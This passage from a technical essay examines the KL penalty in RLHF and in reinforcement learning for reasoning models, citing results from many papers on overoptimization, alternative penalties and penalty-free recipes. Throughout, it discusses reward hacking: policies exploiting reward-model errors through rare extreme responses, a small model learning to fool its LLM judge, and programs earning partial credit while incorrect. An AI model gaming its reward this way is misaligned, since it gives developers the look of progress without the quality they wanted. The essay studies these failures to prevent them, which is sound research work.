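| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, responses above the threshold become rarer so quickly that raising their probability always requires about 10 nats of divergence. With a heavy tail, the required divergence falls toward zero. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model in 99,999 of every 100,000 responses, and the remaining one scores a million points. If those points come from error, users get almost the same responses as they would have without training, while the average reward looks excellent. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

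They also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under these conditions, even a very weak penalty is safe. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that it fails. When the error depends on the kind of response, as with the overrated fluent answer in the four-response example, light tails alone don't make a weak penalty safe.

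To see which case applies to real reward models, the team examined two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts and Pythia's scores for the random strings were approximately normal, which means light tails. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely finds extremes, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead write nothing but the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's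 responses.

The KL penalty therefore protects well against exploits like this one, strings that no normal model would write. The theorem describes a danger that the team did not find in these models, and training might not find such policies even where they exist. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. A bounded reward also removes the problem. Still, a developer who fixes the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, isn't protected if the tails are heavy. The policy can get more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, which adds little divergence, and training puts little pressure on it to improve its ordinary responses.

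### A penalty that charges more for rare responses

The cost of exploits can fall to zero because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. A response that becomes 1,000 times as probable adds only 6.9 to the average, weighted by how often the policy writes it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

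χ²(π,ρ) = Σ π(y)²/ρ(y) − 1

For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, this divergence is about 100 in every row, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer reduces the divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive this penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, such as the supervised model in RLHF. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, a policy whose gold score has started to fall is hacking only once the score drops below its starting value.

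They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires less penalty. A version for single responses is easy to derive. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let c be their correlation. The part of the true reward that the proxy can't predict has a standard deviation of √(1 − c²), and a policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Therefore:

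true gain ≥ c × proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √χ²

If the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 5, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a real improvement of at least 0.26. If χ² is 9, the same gain does not guarantee any improvement. No formula of this kind exists for the KL divergence without an assumption about the tails.

The chi-squared penalty also does better in the four-response example. It can reach an average true value of at most 1.5, compared with 0.46 for the KL penalty, because a response's probability now rises in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. But at that best setting, the policy never produces the ordinary response, which made up 89% of the reference model's outputs. The chi-squared penalty discourages a policy from promoting rare responses but allows it to drop common ones, so it is better suited to keeping the reward model reliable than to preserving variety.

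Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation. Their penalty compares the situations that two policies reach as well as the choices they make in each one. The situations matter in driving, for example, because a few small steering errors can take a car off the road. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and a KL divergence over whole responses already accounts for it. They report that chi-squared penalties often achieved a higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. To estimate the divergence between situations, they had to train an additional network to tell the two policies' behavior apart.

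The guarantee also requires the policy to stay much closer to the reference model than is necessary in practice. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 1.2 million for a policy 14 nats from its reference model. The bound is useless at that distance, yet people liked the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' policy produced at 14 nats.

### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

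Besides restraining the policy, developers can keep improving the reward model, as earlier experiments did with fresh and reweighted labels. Gao and colleagues use their PPO formula to estimate how much fresh labels would help. They assume that a and b stay the same whenever the reward model is retrained, and that distances, measured as √KL, add up across rounds. Under these assumptions, dividing a run into k rounds adds b d log k to the final gold score. At the distance where the gold score would peak in a single round, three rounds would roughly double the gain. They expect the formula to fail if the rounds are very short.

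The 2025 reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues retrains the reward model without new labels. Retraining after every policy update would be ideal but would take too much computation, so the team alternates between retraining the reward model and making many policy updates. The method's gains over standard PPO suggest that the shift in the policy's outputs makes the reward model less accurate.

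As the policy moves away from the reference model, though, the weights become more uneven, and fewer comparisons effectively count. M comparisons from the reference model are worth at most M × e^(−2KL) equally weighted ones. At a KL of 2 nats, 50,000 comparisons are worth no more than about 900, and at 5 nats, no more than about two. Ackermann and colleagues discuss a standard remedy, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of a million becomes a thousand. This makes the estimate more stable but corrects only part of the shift, so training a policy far from its starting point still depends on the reward model's ability to generalize, even with the correction.

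### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Another approach changes which high-scoring responses the policy finds, without changing the reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score. True quality usually changes more gradually, so if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong.

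The gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy's weights to raise the reward, and its length measures how steeply the reward responds. Gradient regularization penalizes long gradients, which favors broad, flat maxima. The team estimates the penalty's effect by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient at slightly different weights.

In one experiment, a small model was trained on school mathematics problems, with a larger model judging its answers. The judge had access to the correct answers, but the small model still learned to fool it. Just as this happened, the gradient grew sharply and the true reward collapsed. With gradient regularization, the reward didn't collapse, and the final model solved more problems. In RLHF, models trained with gradient regularization also won more comparisons judged by GPT than models trained with a KL penalty.

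The same paper provides more direct evidence on whether the reward model's errors track distance from the starting model. It reports experiments with reference resets, a technique from reasoning training that periodically replaces the frozen reference model with a more recent copy of the policy. In the summarization experiments, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and to better results. If the reward model's errors simply grew with distance from the original model, resets should have made results worse, because they let the policy move away in stages. The finding fits the online critic's view that the penalty is useful for slowing the policy's changes and that staying near the original text has little merit.

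The paper acknowledges gaps in the theory behind the method. The proofs assume continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose discrete tokens, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two responses. The method also offers no protection when the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. A reward model that consistently scores longer answers higher could have this kind of error, since each added sentence raises the score only slightly.

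### Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

The most literal way to carry out the reward-model reason would be to estimate the error and subtract it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how much to subtract. They replace the single score with a range of possible scores, which might come from several reward models trained separately. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the cautious reward is

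μ − s²/(2β)

If two responses have the same average score, the policy then does better with the one on which the reward models agree. The more general formula reduces to averaging the models' scores when β is very large and to taking the lowest score when β is very small.

Their derivation also shows a difficulty for the Bayesian interpretation of the penalty. If developers treat the reward as evidence, as Korbak and colleagues do, and average over their uncertainty about it, the sign of the uncertainty term reverses and the reward becomes μ + s²/(2β). Responses with uncertain rewards then gain probability. Penalizing those responses requires a further assumption, and Hahami and colleagues assume that an adversary chooses the true reward from the plausible range.

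The normal approximation can be far too cautious. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 4 and two score it at 0. With β = 1, the general formula gives a reward of about 1.5 and the approximation gives 1.9. With β = 0.1, the general formula gives 0.16, close to the lowest score, but the approximation gives −9.6, far below any model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% when there are five reward models. Hahami and colleagues present only theory, so their formula still needs a test against a well-chosen KL penalty.

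*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* did run experiments, and they suggest that too much caution can be worse than none. It also assumes that the true scores could differ from the reward model's by a limited amount, and it compares two ways of preparing for this. One maximizes the policy's value under the worst plausible scores. The other minimizes the policy's worst regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy that could have been chosen with knowledge of the true scores. The table gives the highest gold score each method reached. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt.

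| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

The winning method has no KL penalty in its objective, so a policy can do well without one. But the algorithm still measures how far the policy has drifted in KL to decide how much error to allow for. In theory, without a reference model in the objective, the ideal policy approaches one that gives every possible response the same probability as this allowance grows, and nearly all possible responses are nonsense. A strong KL penalty instead returns the policy to fluent text. The implemented algorithm uses only responses that the policy has sampled, which should make this problem less severe in practice.

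### Protection against errors that nobody has estimated

The best argument for keeping the KL penalty is that it adds little work. Training already computes the policy's log-probabilities, so the penalty only requires running the frozen reference model on the same responses. Training and running several reward models takes more work, and collecting new comparisons takes even more.

A KL penalty also works when nobody knows what the reward model's errors are. Disagreement among separately trained reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Hahami and colleagues point out that a group of reward models can fail in the same way, which is likely when they are trained on the same labels. If labelers overvalued copied sentences, ten reward models could all score copying highly, and an uncertainty penalty would not discourage it. A KL penalty would still discourage a large increase in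 copying if the reference model rarely copied.

The limit of σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues can make this protection precise, because the same argument applies to losses as well as gains. If the quality of the reference model's responses is normally distributed, a policy within K nats of that model can lower average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, whatever reward it was trained on. The largest possible loss is one standard deviation at half a nat, two at 2 nats, and 5.3 at 14 nats. A loss of 5.3 standard deviations would allow nearly every response to be worse than almost anything the reference model writes. People liked the summarizer at 14 nats, but the KL divergence alone could not have kept it good at that distance, so its quality must have depended on how well the reward model generalized.

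## Training without a learned reward model

In 2025 several teams published recipes for training models to reason with rewards computed by a program instead of a learned reward model. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards success. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Replacing the reward model this way is close to a natural experiment on the two reasons for the KL penalty, because most of the training loop stays the same.

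A program that checks answers works as well on strange text as on ordinary text. Developers who train with one instead of a learned reward model should therefore be able to drop the penalty with little harm, if its purpose is to keep outputs where a reward model is accurate. They would still need it if its purpose is to keep text coherent and varied, because the program checks only the final answer. The reasoning before that answer, often thousands of tokens long, could be in any style or language.

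If the penalty's purpose is to keep text fluent, though, removing it should do less damage here than with a sentiment classifier. A policy that wrote pure nonsense would get its answers wrong, so the reward preserves the coherence the model needs to reach the answer. It doesn't preserve qualities that only a human reader needs, so without a penalty we should expect reasoning that reaches correct answers but is hard to read.

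### Three recipes without a penalty

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 mathematics problems without penalizing divergence from the starting model. They argue that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to write long reasoning can diverge a great deal, so the restriction "is not necessary". Their experiments don't test this argument. They list five changes that together raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 50%. The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping problems on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed. Removing the penalty isn't one of the five changes, so its effect is unknown. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training with very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in leaving out the penalty.

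In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral. They dropped the penalty because the policy diverges substantially anyway, so they couldn't justify the computation needed to run a frozen copy of the starting model, and because they found that a penalty "primarily hinders training". These complaints probably apply to different coefficients, since a penalty too weak to hold the policy back can hardly be the main thing hindering training. They also tried measuring divergence from a moving average of the policy's recent weights, but found it simpler to adjust PPO-style clipping. They don't report scores with and without a penalty.

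In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared subtracting the divergence penalty from the reward, adding it to the training loss, and leaving it out. The version without the penalty had the best average accuracy on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also learned to write longer responses. A similar experiment with a Llama model gave the same ranking. The paper shows these results as training curves without final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

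Their larger model, trained without a penalty from Qwen2.5-32B, scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME and 92.2% on MATH-500. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model from the same starting point for about ten times as many steps, and it scored 47.0% and 91.6%. The recipes differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the effect of the penalty, but the result shows that training can succeed without one.

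### What the penalty costs in accuracy

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed numbers in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained two models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with penalty coefficients from 0 to 1. Lower coefficients led to higher accuracy on new problems from the same source. They also tested the models on college science questions, which were not part of the training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained with the penalty subtracted from the reward, as RLHF usually does.

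| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B before | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 43.0 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 32.6 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| Physics | 28.2 | 41.9 | 50.8 | 43.2 | 61.7 | 67.1 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| Biology | 39.8 | 51.7 | 64.7 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.6 |

Both models scored lower in science with the stronger penalty, although they should have scored higher if the penalty protects abilities outside the training domain. For Qwen, the difference was much larger in science than in mathematics. The answer format may partly explain this. The science questions offer four options, so guessing should give about 25%, but the untrained Qwen model scored only 10% to 17% when it received them in a chat format. The table uses its scores without that format, which were higher. Training probably taught it to give answers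 that the grading program could read, and the penalty would slow that learning too.

The penalty hurts performance more than the formula for the optimal policy suggests. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time. Only problems that the reference model solves less than about once in 22,000 attempts would remain mostly unsolved. At β = 0.05, the threshold is about once in 500 million attempts.

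The formula assumes that a policy can become accurate just by dropping its wrong answers. Real policies use the same weights for every problem, and they improve partly by changing how they write. They check their steps, try alternatives and write at greater length. Each of these changes can increase the divergence, so the penalty discourages changes that improve the answers.

Longer responses can make this worse. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that a penalty subtracted from the reward at every token accumulates over the response, and so may keep responses from growing. If a policy diverges by 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response diverges by 100 nats in total. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 5 points from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. This could explain why Hu and colleagues' penalized policies wrote shorter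 responses.

There is also a problem with how people implement the penalty. GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these recipes, adds an estimate of the divergence to the training loss. For each token the estimate is

ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π)

where ρ and π are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. Averaged over the policy's samples, this gives the right value. But training uses its gradient, and the software computes that gradient as if changing the weights had no effect on which tokens the policy samples. Shah and colleagues show that the result is the gradient of the forward KL at each token, which penalizes the policy for abandoning the reference model's choices. GRPO's penalty therefore isn't quite the one in its stated objective.

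Another common variant adds the plain log ratio, log(π/ρ), to the loss. Its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference model. Several runs with this variant became unstable. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and at β = 0.05 it beat GRPO's version by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. A team that compared GRPO's penalty with no penalty could therefore have overestimated how much a correctly implemented penalty hurts performance, although the correct version still did worse as β rose.

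### Reasoning that people find hard to read

The penalty may still be needed to keep text fluent even when scores rise, because the reward doesn't measure fluency. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company trained a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, rewarding it for correct answers and for marking its reasoning separately from its answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

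DeepSeek had kept a KL penalty throughout, so a penalty doesn't always keep reasoning readable. But this one was extremely weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. If DeepSeek had simply subtracted the penalty from the reward, one point of reward would have offset 1,000 nats of divergence, whereas Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment policy to 10 nats. A policy that always switched languages at a word where the reference model does so once in 10,000 times would have lost less than a hundredth of a point. GRPO rescales rewards, so the actual tradeoff was different, but the penalty was still very small.

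DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, the habits the policy had already picked up no longer added to its divergence. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that the updates balance exploration against stability. With these updates, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but it can't keep the writing close to the original model's.

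Keeping R1-Zero close to its starting model might not have prevented the language mixing. The same supplement suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. Once a response has switched to Chinese, more Chinese is quite probable under such a model, so most of the divergence comes at the switch, as it does when a response turns to an unusual subject.

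Rastogi and colleagues trained without a penalty and saw the same fault. In early experiments, their model frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, producing outputs they describe as coherent but undesirable for users. This is close to what we would expect if the penalty's purpose is to keep text fluent and the reward depends only on the answer.

Neither team strengthened the penalty to reduce language mixing. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that matched the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance on the tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. Rastogi and colleagues translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found the same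 language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer. They report that the model then followed the user's language closely and reasoned as well as before. It scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated versions of the AIME than on the English version, roughly the same gap as the starting model had.

A reward for consistent language has few side effects because it applies to only one property. A KL penalty strong enough to discourage language mixing would also discourage longer reasoning, new ways of checking and everything else that the starting model seldom wrote. But with separate rewards, developers have to notice each fault and find a way to measure it. A program can easily detect mixed languages, but reasoning that skips steps or gives words private meanings would be harder to detect.

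Yu and colleagues found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. They traced this partly to the way GRPO averages the loss within each response, which gives a token in a 20,000-token response one twentieth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Bad patterns in long responses therefore received little correction. They gave every token the same weight instead, and subtracted up to one point from the reward for responses that approached or exceeded the length limit.

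They also had the opposite problem in early runs, when the policy's entropy fell quickly and its responses to some problems became almost identical. They attributed this to PPO's clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to near certainty. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept entropy up. Rastogi and colleagues made the same change after finding an entropy bonus unreliable. With the same bonus coefficient, entropy fell when they trained on mathematics but grew out of control when they added programming.

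These remedies matter for the fluency reason because they show that teams still had to protect coherence and variety, in other ways, after dropping the learned reward model. A model trained with neither the penalty nor these remedies would be a better test of how much the penalty contributes, but somebody would have to read its text as well as check its scores.

### Keeping other abilities

Developers also want to preserve skills that the reward never tests. InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's performance on public tests even though Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty, so one might expect greater losses without one. The reasoning models mostly show gains:

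| Model, trained without a penalty | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Magistral Medium | Calling software tools | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Magistral Medium | Following instructions | 86.8 | 87.4 |

Magistral Medium also improved by 5 points on MMMU, a test with questions about images, although its reinforcement learning used only text. Most of these tests reward careful reasoning, so they could miss losses in other areas. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero was limited at writing and answering open-ended questions, and attributes this to training narrowly on reasoning.

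*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, offers one explanation for the small losses. It measures how much of their earlier ability models lose when they learn a new task. The loss closely follows the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, and a curve based on that divergence explains 96% of the variation. When two models do equally well on the new task, the one trained by reinforcement learning has usually moved less from the original and forgotten less. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, Lambert uses the paper to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

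The paper attributes this to learning from the policy's own outputs. A simple case shows why that would help. If a model sometimes solves a problem, keeping only its correct attempts gives a policy that is always correct, and Dymetman's proof implies that no always-correct policy can diverge less from the model. With a success rate of 10%, the divergence is only 2.3 nats. Supervised training on someone else's solutions also produces correct answers, but it teaches the other writer's wording too, which can add many nats without improving the answers. According to Lambert, training on the model's own outputs fully accounts for the difference in the paper's experiments, and learning from failures as well as successes has no discernible effect.

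Lambert also cites an experiment on navigating streets from images. Researchers trained one version of a model with reinforcement learning and another with supervised training, both using directions such as north and east. When tested with left and right instead, the original model scored 80.8%, the reinforcement-learning version 91.8%, and the supervised version 1.3%.

*RL's Razor* supports part of the case for preserving the starting model, since it suggests that KL divergence is a good measure of how much a model forgets. But it also suggests that reinforcement learning keeps this divergence fairly low by itself. And it measures the forward KL, which rises much more than the usual penalty when a policy drops some of the original outputs. So the correlation doesn't show that adding the usual penalty would prevent forgetting. The closest evidence here to a direct test is Shah and colleagues'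 science scores, which fell as the penalty got stronger. But those scores measured skills that were improving, and a penalty might still help with skills that training erodes.

*RL's Razor* finds that reinforcement learning keeps divergence low compared with other policies that solve the same task. The policy that diverges least can still be far from the starting model, especially if the task calls for thousands of tokens of reasoning that the original model rarely wrote. The finding is therefore consistent with Yu and colleagues and Rastogi and colleagues, who both say that their policies diverged a great deal.

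### Other reasons the penalty was not needed

A rule can also be wrong, and these teams worked hard to make errors rare. Rastogi and colleagues began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. They removed problems that were too easy or too hard, and those where most of a strong model's attempts agreed on an answer different from the official one, which was then probably wrong. Yu and colleagues rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare without misreading a formula. Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions because their rule couldn't grade them well. In preliminary experiments, they found that more complicated rewards left room for exploitation.

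Higher reward still did not always mean greater ability. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on new ones, which they attributed to overfitting. Rastogi and colleagues gave programs partial credit for the share of tests they passed. Training went faster, but accuracy on a programming benchmark ended 2% lower than with all-or-nothing credit, perhaps because the policy was earning points for incorrect programs. Both results resemble the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models, because the reward is an imperfect guide to what people want, but neither included the steep decline found in that work.

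A reward isn't safe just because it comes from a program instead of a network. The melody rules of Jaques and colleagues were also a program, and a melody can satisfy them all and still be poor. A reward for correct answers to thousands of varied mathematics problems covers more of what the developers wanted, because it is hard to get them right without most of the desired ability.

Small updates may have had some of the same effect as the penalty. Hu and colleagues took one gradient step on each batch of 8,192 responses, which worked better than taking several. Rastogi and colleagues saw performance degrade when they divided a batch into more than two parts and updated after each. But small updates can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues made 16 updates per batch. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also set the clipping so loosely that a token's probability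 could grow elevenfold before the limit applied.

The starting models are also far better than the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019. DeepSeek says that its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Size alone doesn't seem to matter much. Hu and colleagues' recipe also improved a model with 0.5 billion parameters, fewer than the 774 million in that GPT-2, although it reached only 31% on MATH-500. Even a small modern model has been trained on much more text than GPT-2 was, and this may be what keeps its writing coherent without a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

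### Recipes in 2026

The trend has continued with agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. Lambert reports that the recipe for GLM-5, a large Chinese model, omits the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipe for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no penalty and no reference model. When Lambert's own group trained TMax, a command-line agent, a small penalty made collapses during training less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

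These collapses seem to have little to do with distance from the starting model. In TMax they became more common when a task took more than ten turns, and didn't occur in tasks of fewer than five. Large training systems often generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the generating program's copy of the model may be several updates behind. The two programs then assign slightly different probabilities to each token. Over a long task these differences add up, and the updates become unreliable. Newer methods, which are successors to PPO's clipping, leave tokens out of the update when the two probabilities differ too much. They don't use the original model.

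An ordinary KL penalty can also help with this problem. Shah and colleagues trained two models on responses from copies of the policy up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005, as long as they subtracted the penalty from the reward or used GRPO's version. That coefficient is a tenth of the lowest nonzero one in their main experiments. Here the penalty helps keep the optimization stable, which is a different purpose from keeping text fluent or keeping the reward model reliable.

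Many developers also want qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, and for these they need a learned reward model. Some methods still leave out the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, allows for errors in the reward instead. The final stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 lasted 1,700 steps and combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 comparisons and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the model wouldn't learn to favor long answers. Even so, it used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

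R1-Zero had trained on rules alone for 10,400 steps, 26 times as long. This difference is consistent with the reward-model explanation, though the two stages differed in more than their rewards, so the ratio doesn't measure how much less DeepSeek trusted the learned ones. Gao and colleagues had found that stopping early works about as well as the penalty. DeepSeek also had to protect fluency in the stage with learned rewards. It lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, from 1 to 0.7 because higher settings produced incoherent text.

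## How the two reasons shaped the size of the penalty

Developers who keep the penalty must also decide how large to make it. Published coefficients for RLHF range from 0.001 to at least 0.5, and papers that give a reason for the penalty often don't connect it to the size of the coefficient. The same coefficient can have different effects in different projects, so it helps to work out first how strongly a given coefficient penalizes divergence.

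### The cost of a nat

When a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, the difference between two scores is the log of the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Training subtracts the penalty from the score, so the penalty is in the same units. With β = 0.05, a policy that diverges by 10 nats loses 0.5 points. Diverging that far increases the total reward only if the average score rises by more than 0.5. When two responses differ by 0.5 points, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 62% of the time. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues found that the human-written summaries they had filtered out of their dataset, many for being too short or too long, scored more than 0.5 points worse on average.

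This conversion fails if somebody rescales the scores. Ziegler and colleagues scaled theirs to a variance of 1, so their β sets the penalty per unit of divergence in standard deviations of the score. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, rescaling halves them, and the same β makes the penalty twice as large relative to the scores.

The penalty also grows with the length of the answer, because it adds up token by token while the reward model gives one score at the end. Suppose a policy diverges by 0.05 nats per token. A 24-token continuation then diverges by 1.2 nats, which at β = 0.05 is a penalty of 0.06 points. A 1,000-token answer diverges by 50 nats, a penalty of 2.5 points, and people would have to prefer it 92% of the time to make up for that. If a developer instead subtracts the average divergence per token, the penalty for the 1,000-token answer is 0.0025 points, so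 two papers could both report β = 0.05 but use penalties that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The sampling temperature also affects the size of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened their reference model before training, using a temperature of 0.7 for most tasks and 0.5 for news summaries. A word that was 100 times less probable than an alternative becomes about 720 times less probable at 0.7 and 10,000 times less probable at 0.5. The same change in wording therefore produces a larger divergence, measured in nats.

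### Choosing a divergence and letting β follow

One way around the problem of units is to choose the divergence and let the training program find β. Ziegler and colleagues did this for the style tasks, because a fixed β didn't reliably produce the same divergence. After each step t, their controller computes how far the divergence is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2:

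e = clip[(KL(π,ρ) − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2]

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.1 and the policy has reached 15 nats. The policy is 50% over the target, but the controller caps the error at 20%, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. At 11 nats, β would rise by only 1%, and at 5 nats it would fall by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, a small part of a run of nearly 2,000 batches. If somebody doubles all the scores, β ends up about twice as large and the policy ends up about the same.

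The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. In their experiment with an automatic sentiment score, Ziegler and colleagues note that moving further from the starting model earned more reward "at the cost of less natural samples". This tradeoff reflects only the fluency reason, because the classifier's score was the true reward in that experiment and there was no reward-model error. The stated purpose of the controller was to make runs comparable. The targets may have been chosen by reading samples and stopping before they became unnatural, but this is an inference.

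The reward-model reason suggests setting the target divergence according to the amount of training data. A reward model trained on 20,000 comparisons should be reliable over a wider range than one trained on 5,000, so its policy could have a larger target. Ziegler and colleagues give one target per task and list no separate ones for different amounts of data. Using the same target makes the comparison between datasets fair, but the experiment could miss some of the benefit of extra labels because no policy could diverge further when it had a better reward model.

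### Fixing β and asking people

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They don't tie these values to either reason. They scaled both sets of scores the same way, so the penalty per nat was about three times as large for the news policy. The news policy's reference model was also sharper, which further increased the penalty for changes in wording.

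A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for both of their main policies. They also ran an overoptimization experiment, in which people judged policies trained at a range of coefficients. Such an experiment is the natural way to choose β if the penalty exists to keep the reward model reliable. But they don't say that they used it to choose 0.05, so here too the link between the penalty's purpose and its size is inferred.

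A fixed β leaves the final divergence open, but there is a rough rule for predicting it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, offer an explanation for why the reward-model score rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, which is that most RLHF makes only small changes to the policy. For a small change, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. If the score gained is c√KL for some constant c, the score minus the penalty is highest at

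KL = c²/(4β²)

Halving β should therefore quadruple the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from three policies that fit this prediction fairly well. The prediction column uses the first policy as its baseline.

| β | Divergence (nats) | Predicted divergence | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | – | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 0.95 |

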